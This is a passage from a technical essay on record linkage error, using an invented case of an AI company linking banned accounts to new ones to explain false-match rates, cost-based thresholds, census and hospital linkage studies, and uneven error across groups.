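The one-to-one limit makes sense only if neither file contains duplicates, as *FlexRL* assumes. But an AI company is looking for duplicates. If a banned user opens five new accounts, the limit allows the banned account to be linked to only one of them, so at least four are missed however strong the evidence is.

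Some methods set looser limits on how many matches a record can have. *Application of Advanced Record Linkage Techniques for Complex Population Reconstruction* (2016) lets a baby in a birth record match brides in several marriage records, because women remarry, but lets each bride match only one baby. A company could similarly let one banned account match many new ones, but let each new account match only one banned account. This rule would still miss links if a user had two banned accounts, or if two banned users shared a new one.

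All the grouping methods above handle shared accounts badly, because they put each account in exactly one group. If two banned users work through the same proxy account, the program must either leave one of them out or merge the two into one actor. A company could link sessions instead of accounts, which would let it assign different uses of one login to different actors. But with 100 sessions per account, the number of possible pairs would rise about 10,000-fold, and each session would contain less evidence than a whole account.

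Control of an account can also change. Suppose the actor with 50 accounts sells one to the actor with 200. The program correctly links that account to the seller's other accounts in spring and to the buyer's accounts in autumn. Transitive closure then merges the two groups, creating roughly 10,000 false claims. Better scoring of pairs would not prevent this, because each link was correct when it was made.

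### Models that allow several accounts per actor

Bayesian entity resolution drops the one-to-one limit, so any number of records can belong to one entity. It treats each record as a possibly distorted copy of an unseen entity's details. The program draws many possible groupings in proportion to their probability. If two accounts are together in 700 of 1,000 groupings, the estimated chance that they belong to the same actor is 70%. A company could then see that the merger of the 50 and the 200 accounts was doubtful, which a single list of groups would not show.

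The main drawback is the amount of computation. Marchant, Kaplan and colleagues (2019) tested an older model, blink, on 10,000 records, and it had not settled on an answer after 11 hours. Their own version, *d-blink*, took 100 seconds, and they ran it on files of up to 660,000 records. *Regression Analysis After Bipartite Bayesian Record Linkage* (2025) notes that newer work handles millions of records by relaxing the one-to-one assumption. That is still well short of 100 million accounts, though a company could run such a model on the few thousand accounts around a serious case. Shared accounts would remain a problem, because d-blink also assigns each record to a single entity.

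### Links with dates

Dates can improve both the scores and the groups. *A Flexible Model for Record Linkage* (2024) lets the chance that a person's details are unchanged fall with the time *t* between two records, for example as

exp(−λt),

where λ is the rate of change. If λ is 0.1 a month, about 90% of people have the same details after one month and 30% after a year. A new device then counts less against a link between accounts used a year apart than between accounts used in the same week.

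*FlexRL* tested this idea on simulated files in which one of four fields changed over time. Modelling the change raised recall from 0.44 to 0.57, while false links stayed at 18% of the total and the running time rose from 3.7 to 4.6 seconds. The simulated data resembled the model's assumptions, so the gain on real accounts may be smaller.

Stored groups go out of date even when the linkage model allows for changes in a person's details. Chaudhary (2026), in *How Fast Stored Household Assignments Go Stale*, built household groups from North Carolina's 2016 voter register, covering 3.6 million people. Eight years later, the file still contained the current addresses of 83% of those who were still registered, but listed exactly the right household for only 32% of the people found. People had moved in or out, died or come of age, so a household could be wrong even when every link to a person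 was right. Groups built from evidence ten months old were right for 76% to 86% of the people found. Rebuilding the groups every year improved accuracy far more than any stricter threshold did.

A company's staff and a reseller's customers come and go, as members of a household do, though surely at different rates. A provider could record the period that the evidence for each link covers, and join two links through the same account only if their periods overlap. For the account that changed hands, this would keep the seller's 50 accounts apart from the buyer's 200, if the provider could tell roughly when the sale took place. The provider would also have to keep old logs and, at each rebuild, repeat the blocking and scoring, which are likely to take much longer than the grouping.

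## How large populations multiply false matches

Suppose an AI company compares 10,000 banned accounts with 500 million live ones to find banned users who have returned. All the figures are invented. The comparison covers five trillion pairs. Of the banned users, 2,000 have come back with one new account each, and the company's program finds 80% of those accounts. Among pairs that belong to different actors, it wrongly links only one in a billion.

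The program therefore makes 1,600 true links and 5,000 false ones, so its precision is

1,600 / (1,600 + 5,000) = 24%.

About three in four of the flagged accounts belong to someone other than the banned user. The company could truthfully say that it wrongly flagged only one live account in 100,000, but that figure doesn't help an employee decide whether to close a flagged account.

In general, if *M* pairs are matches and *N* are not, a program with recall *r* and false match rate *f* has a precision of

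rM / (rM + fN).

To reach 99% precision at the same recall, the program could make only 16 false links alongside its 1,600 true ones, which would require a false match rate of about three in a trillion.

Precision is low because the prior is small. Sayers and colleagues calculate the prior by dividing the expected number of matches by the number of pairs, which here gives 2,000 / (5 × 10¹²), or one in 2.5 billion. A pair needs a match weight of 31.2 to reach even odds, and 37.8 to reach 99%. In the earlier example, the two accounts that shared a device, an address and a surname had a weight of 26.9 and a 56% chance of being a match. With this prior, their chance would be under 5%.

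Precision can also fall when the program doesn't change. If bans became a better deterrent and only 200 users returned, the program would make 160 true links and still 5,000 false ones, a precision of 3%.

### When fewer comparisons help

Blocking does little to reduce the number of false links, because most of the pairs it skips would have scored far below the threshold anyway. If blocking cut the five trillion pairs to five billion, the program might still make nearly all of its 5,000 false links, and its false match rate would rise to about one in a million. A false match rate therefore means little unless the company also says which pairs it counted.

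Excluding live accounts that are unlikely to belong to a returning user raises precision. Suppose 90% of returning users open their new account within a month of the ban, and 10 million accounts open in any month. Comparing each banned account only with the 10 million opened in the month after its ban gives 10¹¹ pairs. At one false match per billion pairs, the program would make 100 false links and 1,440 true ones. Precision would rise to 94%, but the company would miss the 10% of returning users who waited longer than a month.

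### Why small tests are misleading

A company might test its program on 1,000 banned accounts and 1,000 new accounts that it knows the same people opened. These form a million pairs. A program with a false match rate of one in a billion would almost certainly make no false links among them, so its precision in the test would be 100%.

According to *Big Data is not the New Oil* (Christen and Schnell, 2021), a common misconception about population data is that linkage error rates do not depend on database size. In a larger file, more people share each name and town, so more pairs of records look alike. Christen and Schnell add that developers often test new methods on small public files or synthetic data, because privacy rules keep them from getting real population files.

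Johndrow, Lum and Dunson (2017), in *Theoretical Limits of Record Linkage and Microclustering*, calculate what share of a population can be linked correctly by name alone. They imagine two complete lists of the same population that have only names in common. If 50 people are called John Smith, pairing their records at random gives one correct link on average, and the average is still one if there are 500. The expected share of correct links is therefore the number of different names divided by the number of people, and no algorithm can improve on it without another field. They estimate this share at 28% for the United States, assuming that first and last names are independent. Any dependence would tend to lower it.

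Johndrow and colleagues also show that data errors do more harm to linkage as a population grows. More people share the same range of values, so a smaller error is enough to mistake one person for another. Linkage stays accurate only if the measurements become more precise or the linker adds more fields.

As the number of candidates grows, some kinds of evidence lose accuracy much faster than others. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) forecasts how often a technique will pick the right person in larger populations. In one of its examples, a technique is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000, and the paper forecasts 21% among 10,000. Identification by writing style loses accuracy quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 people. But the paper forecasts that one face-recognition system would be right 62% of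 the time among everyone on Earth, and that simple browser fingerprints would identify 75% of four billion devices.

The last two forecasts are shaky because they extrapolate hundreds or thousands of times beyond the data. When Rocher and colleagues tested their method on populations ten times larger than the sample, its typical error was 5 percentage points for exact matching and 10 for machine-learning techniques. For populations a thousand times larger, the errors were 29 and 23 points.

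Their forecasts also assume that the person sought is among the candidates. In the invented case, 8,000 of the 10,000 banned users never returned. A program that linked every banned account to the most similar live one would be wrong about all 8,000, so its precision could not exceed 20% even if it correctly linked all 2,000 who did return.

### What a higher threshold costs

We can estimate how many true links the company would lose by raising its threshold if we assume that match weights follow two bell curves of equal width, one for same-actor pairs and one for different-actor pairs. We place the curves so that a single threshold gives both the 80% recall and the one-in-a-billion false match rate of the original case.

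| False match rate | True links | False links | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1,780 | 50,000 | 3% |
| 1 in a billion | 1,600 | 5,000 | 24% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1,367 | 500 | 73% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 1,106 | 50 | 96% |
| 1 in a trillion | 845 | 5 | 99% |

Raising precision from 24% to 99% reduces the number of returning users found from 1,600 to 845. Results would probably be worse with real accounts. Relatives who share a device and an address produce far more high-scoring false pairs than a bell curve predicts, so a stricter threshold would remove fewer of them.

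Precision is an average over all the links, and the weakest links are much less reliable. At the threshold with 96% precision, a pair that only just passes has about a 70% chance of being a match, so the average understates the risk of error for someone who loses an account over that pair.

### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Choosing among these thresholds requires a view on how bad each kind of error is. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* describes a rule that Tepping proposed in 1968, which is to take whichever action has the lowest expected cost. Let *p* be the posterior probability that a pair is a match, c_F the cost of acting on a false match, and c_M the cost of missing a true one. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are

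link: (1 − p) × c_F

do not link: p × c_M.

Linking is cheaper when p × c_M is greater than (1 − p) × c_F, which rearranges to

p > c_F / (c_F + c_M).

If a false match does as much harm as a missed one, the company should link any pair that is more likely than not to be a match. If a false match does 20 times as much harm, the company should link a pair only when the probability of a match is above 20/21, or about 95%.

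Because the posterior odds are the prior odds times 2^W, the same rule can be written as a threshold on the match weight:

W > log₂(c_F / c_M) − log₂(prior odds).

The first term depends on what the company plans to do with the link, and the second on the population it searches. With the prior in the invented case, the second term adds 31.2.

A company that might warn a user, ban them or report them to the police therefore needs a separate threshold for each action. A customer can ignore a mistaken warning, but a mistaken ban can cut someone off from their work, and a mistaken police report is worse still. The ratios of harm between errors used below are invented, and the counts assume the same bell curves as before.

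| Action | c_F : c_M | Probability needed | Weight needed | True links | False links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1 : 2 | 33% | 30.2 | 1,279 | 226 |
| Ban | 20 : 1 | 95.2% | 35.5 | 855 | 5 |
| Police referral | 1,000 : 1 | 99.9% | 41.2 | 451 | 0.1 |

If the company used the warning threshold for bans, it would catch 424 more returning users but wrongly ban about 220 more customers. At these ratios, the weighted total of its errors would be about four times as high.

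A severe action doesn't always need a higher threshold, because missing a match can also do serious harm. If someone has threatened to kill people, failing to tell the police could be worse than sending them to the wrong person. However, a referral prevents an attack only if the person would otherwise have carried it out, so the company has to multiply the harm of the attack by the probability that they would have. Similarly, if a banned user can open another account in five minutes, a ban prevents little harm, which raises the threshold for a ban. Legal standards of proof may also rule out an action that this calculation favours.

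### Leaving some pairs undecided

Tepping's rule also covers clerical review, if the company can assign it a loss (a number for how bad an outcome is). *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* derives limits for leaving a record undecided. In simple cases, the program should link only if the chance of a false match is below the loss for an undecided record divided by the loss for a false match. It should reject a link only if the chance of a match is below the loss for an undecided record divided by the loss for a missed match.

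Suppose reviewing a possible ban is a tenth as bad as missing a returning user. The company would ban automatically only when the probability of a match is above 99.5% (1 − 0.1/20), reject the match when it is below 10% (0.1/1), and review everything between. Under the bell curves, it would ban about 600 accounts automatically, with less than one mistake on average. Reviewers would get about 1,780 pairs, about 830 of them real matches. A company with 500 million accounts could review that many, but the reviewers would need evidence that the program did not have.

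All these thresholds depend on the probabilities being right. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* reports that the error rates linkers set or estimate under the Fellegi–Sunter model do not hold in practice. This is partly why the staff who matched the 1990 US census to a follow-up survey chose their thresholds by "eyeballing" lists of pairs. In the earlier example of relatives who share a computer, ignoring dependence between fields made the odds ten times too high. That adds 3.3 to the match weight, which is more than half the 5.3 gap between the thresholds for a warning and a ban.

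Tepping suggested estimating the probabilities directly, by having reviewers check a sample of pairs with each pattern of agreement. This could work for warnings, but probably not for police referrals. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one link in 1,000 is false, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 links and find no errors, but only 451 links in the invented case pass the referral threshold.

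### Crosscheck and voters with the same name and birthday

US election officials have linked records on this scale using much weaker evidence. The Interstate Crosscheck program, which Kansas ran for a group of states, looked for people registered to vote in more than one state by listing every pair of registrations from different states with the same first name, last name and date of birth. In 2012 it checked more than 45 million registrations and flagged more than a million. By 2017 it covered 98 million registrations from 28 states, according to the Associated Press (2019).

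In *One Person, One Vote*, Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) investigated how many such pairs were one person voting twice. They began with a national file of 126 million votes cast in the 2012 presidential election. They removed seven states with unreliable records and everyone listed as born on the first of a month, since officials sometimes enter that date when they don't know the real one. Among the remaining 104 million votes, 763,133 pairs had the same name and date of birth.

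Most of these were coincidences. If 200 voters called Michael Smith were born in 1970, they form 19,900 pairs, and about one pair in 365 will share a birthday by chance. That makes 54.5 expected coincidences. Goel and colleagues estimate the number of double voters in such a group as

k = (m − q × n(n − 1)/2) / (1 − q),

where *n* is the number of votes in the group, *m* the number of pairs with the same birthday, and *q* the chance that two different people in it share a birthday. If the file showed 60 pairs of Michael Smiths with the same birthday, the estimate would be 5.5 double voters. It would not reveal which pairs they were.

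The estimates for all the groups added up to 21,724 double votes, with a standard error of 1,728, so about 97% of the pairs were two different people. Scaled up to all 129 million votes cast, the estimate was 33,346 double voters, or about one in 4,000 voters.

An error of 1% in the number of coincidences would change the estimate by about a third. Birthdays are not spread evenly over the year, and women called June are often born in June. Allowing for such patterns lowered the estimate by about 25%. People with the same first name also tend to be of similar age, because names go in and out of fashion. An earlier method that ignored this and assumed evenly spread birthdays would have given about 200,000 double votes. Treating related fields as independent made coincidences look like matches, as it did with relatives' accounts.

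Even the lower figure may be mostly clerical error. About 1.6 million voters in the sample had a second registration in another state, often left behind after a move. If a poll worker or clerk marks the old registration as used, the voter appears to have voted twice. Goel and colleagues calculate that an error rate of 1.3% would explain nearly all the apparent double votes. They checked polling-place records in Philadelphia and found that 1% of registrations with no vote in the poll book had one in the electronic file. If that rate held nationally, about 10,000 double votes would remain, but data from one city aren't enough to establish a national rate.

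### What cancelling registrations would have cost

Goel and colleagues checked the estimate using the 100,140 pairs that Crosscheck sent to Iowa in 2012. For 34,900 of them, both states had the last four digits of the voter's Social Security number. Two different people share those digits only one time in 10,000, so the digits show fairly reliably whether both records in a pair belong to one person.

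| Registration used to vote in 2012 | Same digits (one person) | Different digits (two people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the older | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Only the newer, or date unknown | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| Neither | 14,008 | 3,178 |
| Total | 25,987 | 8,913 |

The rule had a precision of 74% for finding people with two registrations. Among pairs in which both registrations had voted, its precision was only 0.5%, since just 7 of 1,483 pairs were one person. The evidence in both cases was agreement on name and birthday, but the prior probabilities were very different because many people move without cancelling their old registration and hardly anyone votes twice. The statistical model had predicted a precision of 0.6% for these states, which is good support for the method.

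Crosscheck advised states to cancel the older registration in a pair if the digits matched and the middle names were consistent. Indiana law told officials to cancel an older Indiana registration if the name and date of birth matched one in another state. But 2,542 people in the Iowa data had voted only with their older registration. The older registration can be the one in use because some states record the date of the latest change instead of the original registration, and because people sometimes move back to a state where they registered years before. Cancelling the older registration in every pair with matching digits would have prevented seven double votes and put 363 legitimate votes at risk for each one prevented. In the 2014 data, the figure was 224 legitimate votes for each double vote.

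These losses all come from correct links. A state that cancelled on name and birthday alone would also have removed voters who matched another registration only by coincidence. In the Iowa data, 3,154 such people (1,476 + 1,678) had voted with the older registration. Including them raises the ratio to about 814 legitimate votes impeded for each double vote prevented. The data cover only pairs with known digits in states that chose to take part, so the ratio could differ elsewhere. Goel and colleagues note that even if double voting were five to ten times as common, cancellation would still impede many more legitimate votes than it would prevent double votes.

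Crosscheck stopped for other reasons. Hegeman reported for the Associated Press that states had not used it since 2017, when a Homeland Security audit found security flaws, and that Kansas suspended it to settle a lawsuit over leaked voter data.

An AI company could use the method of Goel and colleagues to measure ban evasion without accusing anyone. For the 10,000 banned accounts, the program declares 6,600 links. If the company knows that chance alone would produce about 5,000, it can estimate that 1,600 links are correct, even though it cannot tell which ones. But if the figure for chance were 10% too low, the company would count 500 innocent customers as returning banned users.

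## Error rates measured in census and health data

In the invented case, the company knew how many returning users its program found and how many other customers it linked by mistake. In practice, linkers have to measure both. They can test the program on records whose true matches they already know, look for impossible results, have people check a sample of links, or calculate the errors from a statistical model. Census offices and health researchers have tried all four methods. In their working systems, the share of links that are false ranges from about five in 100,000 to perhaps one in ten.

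### Testing on known matches

Researchers receive Hospital Episode Statistics, the national file of hospital admissions in England, without names. A program gives two admissions the same patient code only if sex and date of birth agree. The two admissions must also share a National Health Service (NHS) number, or a postcode and the hospital's own patient number, or just a postcode if the NHS numbers don't conflict.

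*Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* (Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues, 2015) was the first study to check this program against an outside standard. It tested the program on 166,406 admissions to children's intensive care units, using a national audit that assigns its own patient numbers and has staff review doubtful cases by hand. By the audit's numbering, 88,596 admissions should have been linked to the same patient's other admissions. The program missed 3,609 of these (4.1%) and wrongly linked 176 of the other 77,810 (0.2%). In a count of readmissions, false matches partly offset missed ones by adding readmissions that never happened, and the study reports a net undercount of 3.8%.

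Missing NHS numbers contributed to 131 of the 176 false matches. In 110 of those, the two children had the same sex, birthday and postcode, as many twins do. In about a third of the missed matches, the NHS number and the postcode were each different or missing.

The audit's numbers are a good standard, but they are not independent, because the audit also links records by date of birth, postcode and NHS number. A mistake common to both methods would not show up. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues suspect that the national file has more errors than they found, because its data are of lower quality than the audit's.

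The national file also doesn't record which baby belongs to which mother. Harron, Doidge and colleagues (2017), in *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data*, tested a program that matches them using details such as the hospital, the mother's age and the length of the pregnancy. They could check its results for 72,817 babies because computer systems at fifteen hospitals held the mother's and baby's NHS numbers on one record. The program linked 636 babies to the wrong mother (0.9% of its links) and 297 to nobody, so it found the right mother for 98.7% of babies. The length of the pregnancy was missing from nearly 80% of the unlinked records, compared with 12% of the correctly linked ones.

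The U.S. Census Bureau's *Record Linkage and the Person Identification Validation System (PVS)* describes a system that gives each person in a file a unique identifier by comparing their details with Social Security data. In *Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rate for the Person Identification Validation System*, Layne, Wagner and Rothhaas (2014) took records whose Social Security number, name and date of birth had already been verified. They removed the number and ran the system again to see whether it identified the same person.

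When Medicare records were linked using a search that included addresses, 2,585 of 52.4 million links were wrong, or 0.005%. When a commercial data vendor's file was linked using a search on name, sex and date of birth, 6.6% of links were wrong, more than a thousand times the Medicare rate. Half the birth dates in the vendor's file were missing, and 13% of the days of birth fell on the first of the month. The 6.6% overstates the error rate in ordinary use, because stricter searches run first and few records reach this one. However, people with a verified Social Security number are probably easier to identify than the people the system is meant for, whose records lack one.

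### Known non-matches and impossible results

Someone linking records may know that a particular record has no match, even without knowing the correct matches for other records. *Assessing data linkage quality in cohort studies* (Harron, Doidge and Goldstein, 2020) describes a study that linked prisoners to a register of deaths. Of 311 prisoners who had died in prison, the program linked 275 to a death and missed 36 (11.6%). Of 7,558 who were alive and still in prison, it wrongly linked 23 to a death (0.3%).

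These figures measure whether the program correctly identified each prisoner as alive or dead, so a dead prisoner linked to a stranger's death record counts as a success even though the link is wrong. The figures aren't enough to calculate precision, which also depends on the share of all the prisoners who had died.

Some false matches are visible in the linked data, as when a patient appears to receive care after dying, a man has a caesarean, or someone enters hospitals in different parts of the country on one day. Researchers can count such cases without names or addresses, using files that identify people only by code. The count misses false matches between people with compatible histories, because the combined record looks like that of an ordinary patient. An impossible result can also occur because a clerk typed the wrong sex, and the link may then be correct.

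### What clerical review can and cannot measure

Most people who link records have no file of known matches, so they estimate errors by having reviewers check a sample of pairs. For its longitudinal census, the Australian Bureau of Statistics had 2,583 pairs reviewed. It applied the share rejected at each match weight to all the links with that weight. It estimated that 5.3% of links were false, and widened this to about 5–10% to allow for uncertainty. The links covered 82% of the census sample.

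That range depends heavily on the 30 pairs from the first pass. Finding no errors among them is compatible with up to about 9.5% of first-pass pairs being false, in which case the figure for the whole file would be about 12%.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Yancey's *Record Linkage* compares ways of matching the 1990 US census to a follow-up survey. Matching entirely by hand would have taken 3,000 clerks six months, with 5% false matches. In the actual operation, computers made 75% of the matches, 200 clerks finished the rest in six weeks, and the false match rate was 0.2%. The manual figures are scaled up from a sample, so the comparison is rough, but that is unlikely to account for a 25-fold difference in false match rates.

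Census offices put this much effort into matching because small errors distort the population estimate. Suppose a census counts 9,000 people in an area, and an independent survey finds 900, of whom 810 are also in the census. This suggests that the census reached 90% of the population, which would then be 10,000. If the linker misses 1% of the 810 matches, the estimate rises to about 10,100. The estimated number of people the census missed rises from 1,000 to about 1,100, an increase of 10%.

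Tomlin and Edwards's *2021 Census to Census Coverage Survey Matching Results* reports that matching the 2021 census of England and Wales to its coverage survey had to finish in eight weeks. Programs matched 93% of people, up from 70% in 2011, and clerks decided on likely pairs that the programs could not settle. To estimate how many matches this process missed, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) had clerks search the census for the people in unmatched survey records. The UK Statistics Authority's *Quality Control and Quality Assurance Strategy for 2021 Census to CCS Person* (2021) also lists a plan to check the results against the ONS Longitudinal Study, which follows a sample of people from census to census.

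The census office estimated precision and recall for people at 99.96% each. But the recall figure depends on clerks finding the matches that the programs missed. If neither the programs nor a clerk could find someone's census record, that person counts as absent from the census, and the estimate doesn't include the missed match.

A similar doubt applies to a larger linkage, between the 2021 census and the NHS's patient register. The Office for National Statistics linked 95.75% of census records and estimated recall at 99.99%. If both figures are right, nearly all of the roughly 2.4 million unlinked records belong to people with no entry in the register. That is possible, but the recall estimate would be much the same if many of those people were in the register under details that nobody recognised as theirs.

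### Reviewing the ambiguous pairs first

Reviewing pairs at random wastes much of the reviewers' time on easy ones. Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, divide pairs into ten bands by match probability, then subdivide each band by which fields agree, by gender and by how ambiguous the records are. They measure ambiguity partly by the number of plausible candidates that a record has. If a record's possible matches have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, given that one of them is right, this number is

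exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Two equally likely candidates give 2, while candidates at 90% and 10% give 1.4, because the record has one clear favourite.

The linker then chooses a margin of error for the estimated match rate in each group, and a standard sampling formula gives the number of pairs to review. For a group of 1,000 pairs of which about half are matches, a margin of 10 percentage points requires 88 reviews and a margin of 5 points requires 278. Lam and colleagues set tighter margins for high-scoring pairs and for ambiguous records.

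The design was tested on 478,307 pairs whose true match status was known. The estimated overall match rate was off by an average of 4.2 percentage points when 22.9% of the pairs were reviewed, and 9.3 points when 7.2% were. In the highest band, the error was 0.01 points at both review levels. In the fifth band, where about a quarter of the pairs were matches, it rose from 11 points to 23 when fewer pairs were reviewed.

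The design therefore seems useful for checking links a program would accept automatically, but not for measuring the overall match rate. A simple random sample of 22.9% of the pairs would usually estimate that rate to within 0.3 points. The larger sample's error never exceeded 4.28 points across five runs, barely above its average, which suggests bias in the method rather than chance. The test also treated every reviewer's decision as correct, but Lam and colleagues expect real reviewers to make more mistakes on ambiguous records.

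### Estimating errors from the model's own probabilities

If a program gives each pair a probability of being a match, the linker can estimate the errors without reviewing any pairs. *Decision Rules and Error-Rate Estimation for Record Linkage Using a Probability Model* (Block, 2018) proposes this for Canada's register of electors. A thousand links with a match probability of 99% and a hundred with 90% should contain about 20 false matches, 10 from each group. The linker can estimate the missed matches by adding up the match probabilities of the rejected pairs.

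Block gets the probabilities from dates of birth. In true matches they agree fully 98.77% of the time, according to a check of 49,000 records, and in pairs of different people about 0.01% of the time. Suppose that, among pairs whose names and addresses agree to a certain degree, 60% also have the same date of birth. About 60.7% of those pairs must then be matches, because

0.607 × 98.77% + 0.393 × 0.01% ≈ 60%.

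This method assumes that different people share a birthday only by chance, which is untrue of twins. Block had not yet compared the method's error estimates with those from other methods.

Adding up match probabilities to estimate the number of matches fails badly when the probabilities are wrong. In the data that Lam and colleagues used, the program gave one band of 53,107 pairs an average match probability of 2%, but 71% of them were matches. Across the seven lowest bands, the probabilities add up to about 9,000 matches, but the true number was about 98,000.

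Layne and colleagues also tried a model that fits two bell curves to the match weights, similar to those used above to compare thresholds. For the main Medicare address searches, it estimated that 2.2% of links were false, but the actual figure was 0.004%. For the commercial birth-date search, it estimated 1.7%, but the actual figure was 6.6%. The actual weights were concentrated in a few tall spikes rather than bell curves. In *Automatically Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates*, Winkler offers a method for files in which true matches are well separated from other pairs, but considers estimating the rates in general "likely impossible" without known matches.

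### Adding records of people who do not exist

Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025), in *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage*, avoid relying on the program's probabilities. They add synthetic records to the larger of two files, generated to resemble the real ones, and run the linkage as usual. Any link to a synthetic record must be false. The false share of the real links is then approximately

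(links to synthetic records × real records / synthetic records) / links between real records.

Suppose a researcher adds 1,000 synthetic records to a file of 10,000 real ones. If the program makes 500 links between real records and four to synthetic records, about 40 of the 500 are false, or 8%, because the file has ten times as many real records as synthetic ones. Robach and colleagues borrowed the idea from protein research, where scientists use decoy sequences to estimate how often their software reports false hits. They recommend making the synthetic records 10% of the file and averaging several runs.

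In a test on Italian survey files with known matches, the share of links that were false was 23%, 70% and 42% for three linkage programs, and the method estimated about 20%, 64% and 43%. The second program, fastLink, produced probabilities that implied a false share of only 13%. Over all the tests, the method's error averaged about 15% of the true value. For a Dutch linkage of siblings' birth records that nobody had been able to verify, the method suggested a false share of 1% or less.

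The estimates can show when a linked file is unfit for use. Robach and colleagues simulated a relationship with a true strength of 20 across the Italian files. The strength measured from fastLink's links was 1.8, because most of them joined unrelated people. With FlexRL's links it was 12.2, rising to 15.0 after a higher threshold cut the estimated share of false links from 39% to 18%.

The method is less reliable when false links are rare. In northern Italy, it estimated that about 17% of one program's links were false, when the actual share was 7%. In the invented case, an AI company with 99% precision would have 16 false links, so it should expect only 1.6 links to synthetic accounts. A single run might find none, one or three, which multiplied by ten would give estimates of 0, 10 or 30 false links. Averaging would help, but it would require running the whole linkage many times.

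A more basic problem is that the method would miss most false links between relatives in the same household, because a generator that learns general patterns will rarely produce a stranger with the same device, internet address and surname as a real customer. A generator that reproduced such rare combinations would also copy the details of banned users who had returned, and the method would count those correct links as false. The method also does not estimate missed matches.

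### Errors per pair, per link and per person

The same errors give different rates depending on what they are divided by. The 176 false matches in the English hospital study made up 0.2% of the program's links. They affected 115 of 25,786 linked patients, or 0.4%. The admissions formed 13.8 billion possible pairs, so if each false match involved one pair, the rate per pair was about 13 in a billion.

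Publications don't always make clear which rate they report. Yancey defines the false match rate in words as the chance that a link is false, but the formula beside it gives the chance that two records of different people get linked. The 0.2% for 1990 must be a share of links, because if it were a share of pairs, linking two lists of 10,000 people each would produce about 200,000 false links.

In the table below, the rates per pair are calculated from the published counts and the approximate sizes of the files.

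| Linkage | False matches per billion pairs | False share of links | Missed share of true matches | Share of people affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English hospital admissions | 13 | 0.2% | 4.1% | 0.4% of linked patients had a false match |
| English mothers and babies | – | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.9% of babies linked to the wrong mother |
| US census and survey, 1990 | – | 0.2% | – | – |
| US person identification, Medicare address search | – | 0.005% | 1.2% | – |
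| US person identification, commercial birth-date search | – | 6.6% | – | – |
| Australian census, 2006–2011 | 2 | 5–10% | Unknown | 18% of people not linked, rightly or wrongly |
| UK census and survey, 2021 | 0.007 | 0.04% | 0.04% | – |
| Prisoners and death register | – | – | – | 0.3% of the living linked to a death, 11.6% of the dead not linked |

The rates per pair are the relevant comparison for the invented case, in which the company had to keep false matches to about three per trillion pairs to reach 99% precision. The UK census, which used full names, birth dates, addresses and a team of clerks, came close at about seven per trillion. At the English hospital program's rate, the company would make about 64,000 false links and 1,600 true ones.

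### Why AI accounts are harder to link

The UK Statistics Authority's *Quality of admin data linkage* (2023) warns that linkage quality "has limits that may never be fully resolved", even with cooperative people and official records. AI companies have some advantages over a census office, because computers record devices and internet addresses without typing errors and an active account leaves far more data than a census form. For customers who aren't hiding their identity, error rates might be as low as some of those in the table.

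Unlike patients, banned users have a reason to hide, and they can replace most of the details a company would use to link their accounts. A date of birth stays the same for life and is almost always right on Canada's electoral register, but a user can change a payment card, device or internet address in an afternoon. A recall of 96% or 99% among patients is therefore weak evidence of recall among banned users.

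The UK census clerks could also compare names, addresses and other members of the household, and search a nearly complete list of the population. An AI company's reviewers have no list of everyone who might be behind an account.

The consequences differ too. Researchers use linked hospital records mainly to calculate averages, so 176 false matches hardly change a readmission rate, and nobody loses treatment because of the study. The electoral register is closer to an AI company's position, because a false match there can corrupt a voter's entry or remove the voter from the list. Block explains that Elections Canada considers this worse than a missed match, partly because false information is harder to remove from someone's record. A later change of address often reveals a missed match.

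## Which groups are linked less accurately

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups of people. The program that links English hospital admissions missed 4.1% of true matches in children's intensive care. It missed true matches and made false ones more often for Black children than for White children. Statisticians call this differential linkage error. It arises partly because a program uses one set of m- and u-probabilities for everyone, and some people's records differ from the average in predictable ways.

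### Why some records are harder to link

The simplest reason some groups are linked less accurately is that their records have more missing fields. A blank field adds no weight, so a true match may not reach the threshold. *Data Linkage* (Bohensky, Jolley and colleagues, 2010) describes a study that relied on Social Security numbers to link mothers to their babies' birth records. The number was missing for 21.4% of mothers under 18 but only 3.2% of those aged 25 to 29, so the study was likely to lose young mothers.

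Names from another script or naming system often appear in different forms in two files. One clerk writes Mohammed and another Muhammad, or a Chinese surname comes first on one form and last on the next. Limburg, Motro and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Health Disparities by Integrating Electronic Health Records with Census Data*, mention Hispanic patients who have more than one surname. All this lowers the m-probability. Suppose surnames agree in 95% of true matches on average, but in only 70% for people with transliterated names. With a u of 0.002, the program gives a disagreement on surname a weight of

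log₂(0.05 / 0.998) = −4.3,

when the right figure for this group is

log₂(0.30 / 0.998) = −1.7.

The program therefore understates the odds of a match sixfold whenever their surnames disagree, and it will miss more of their true matches.

Names that many people share raise the u-probability and so lead to false matches. *Sociodemographic differences in linkage error* (Randall, Brown and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Vietnamese women, a very large proportion of whom have the middle name Thi.

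Frequent moves leave the same person with different addresses in different records, which affects young adults most. Name changes cause the same problem with surnames, and affect women more than men in countries where wives take their husband's name. In one Australian file that Randall's group studied, the program missed 3.8% of women's matches and 1.9% of men's. The other three files showed little difference between the sexes, so name changes don't always matter much.

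A shared address does little to identify which resident a record describes. The English hospital program ignores communal postcodes when a postcode, sex and date of birth are the best evidence it has. This avoids linking the records of two residents of the same institution, but it also leaves those residents with one fewer field to match on than everyone else.

### How an average u-probability misjudges common surnames

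In the earlier example of two accounts, the shared billing surname had an m of 0.7 and a u of 0.002. That u is an average over all pairs of customers. If 2% of customers have a certain surname, the chance that another customer picked at random shares it is 0.02. The evidence from agreement is then

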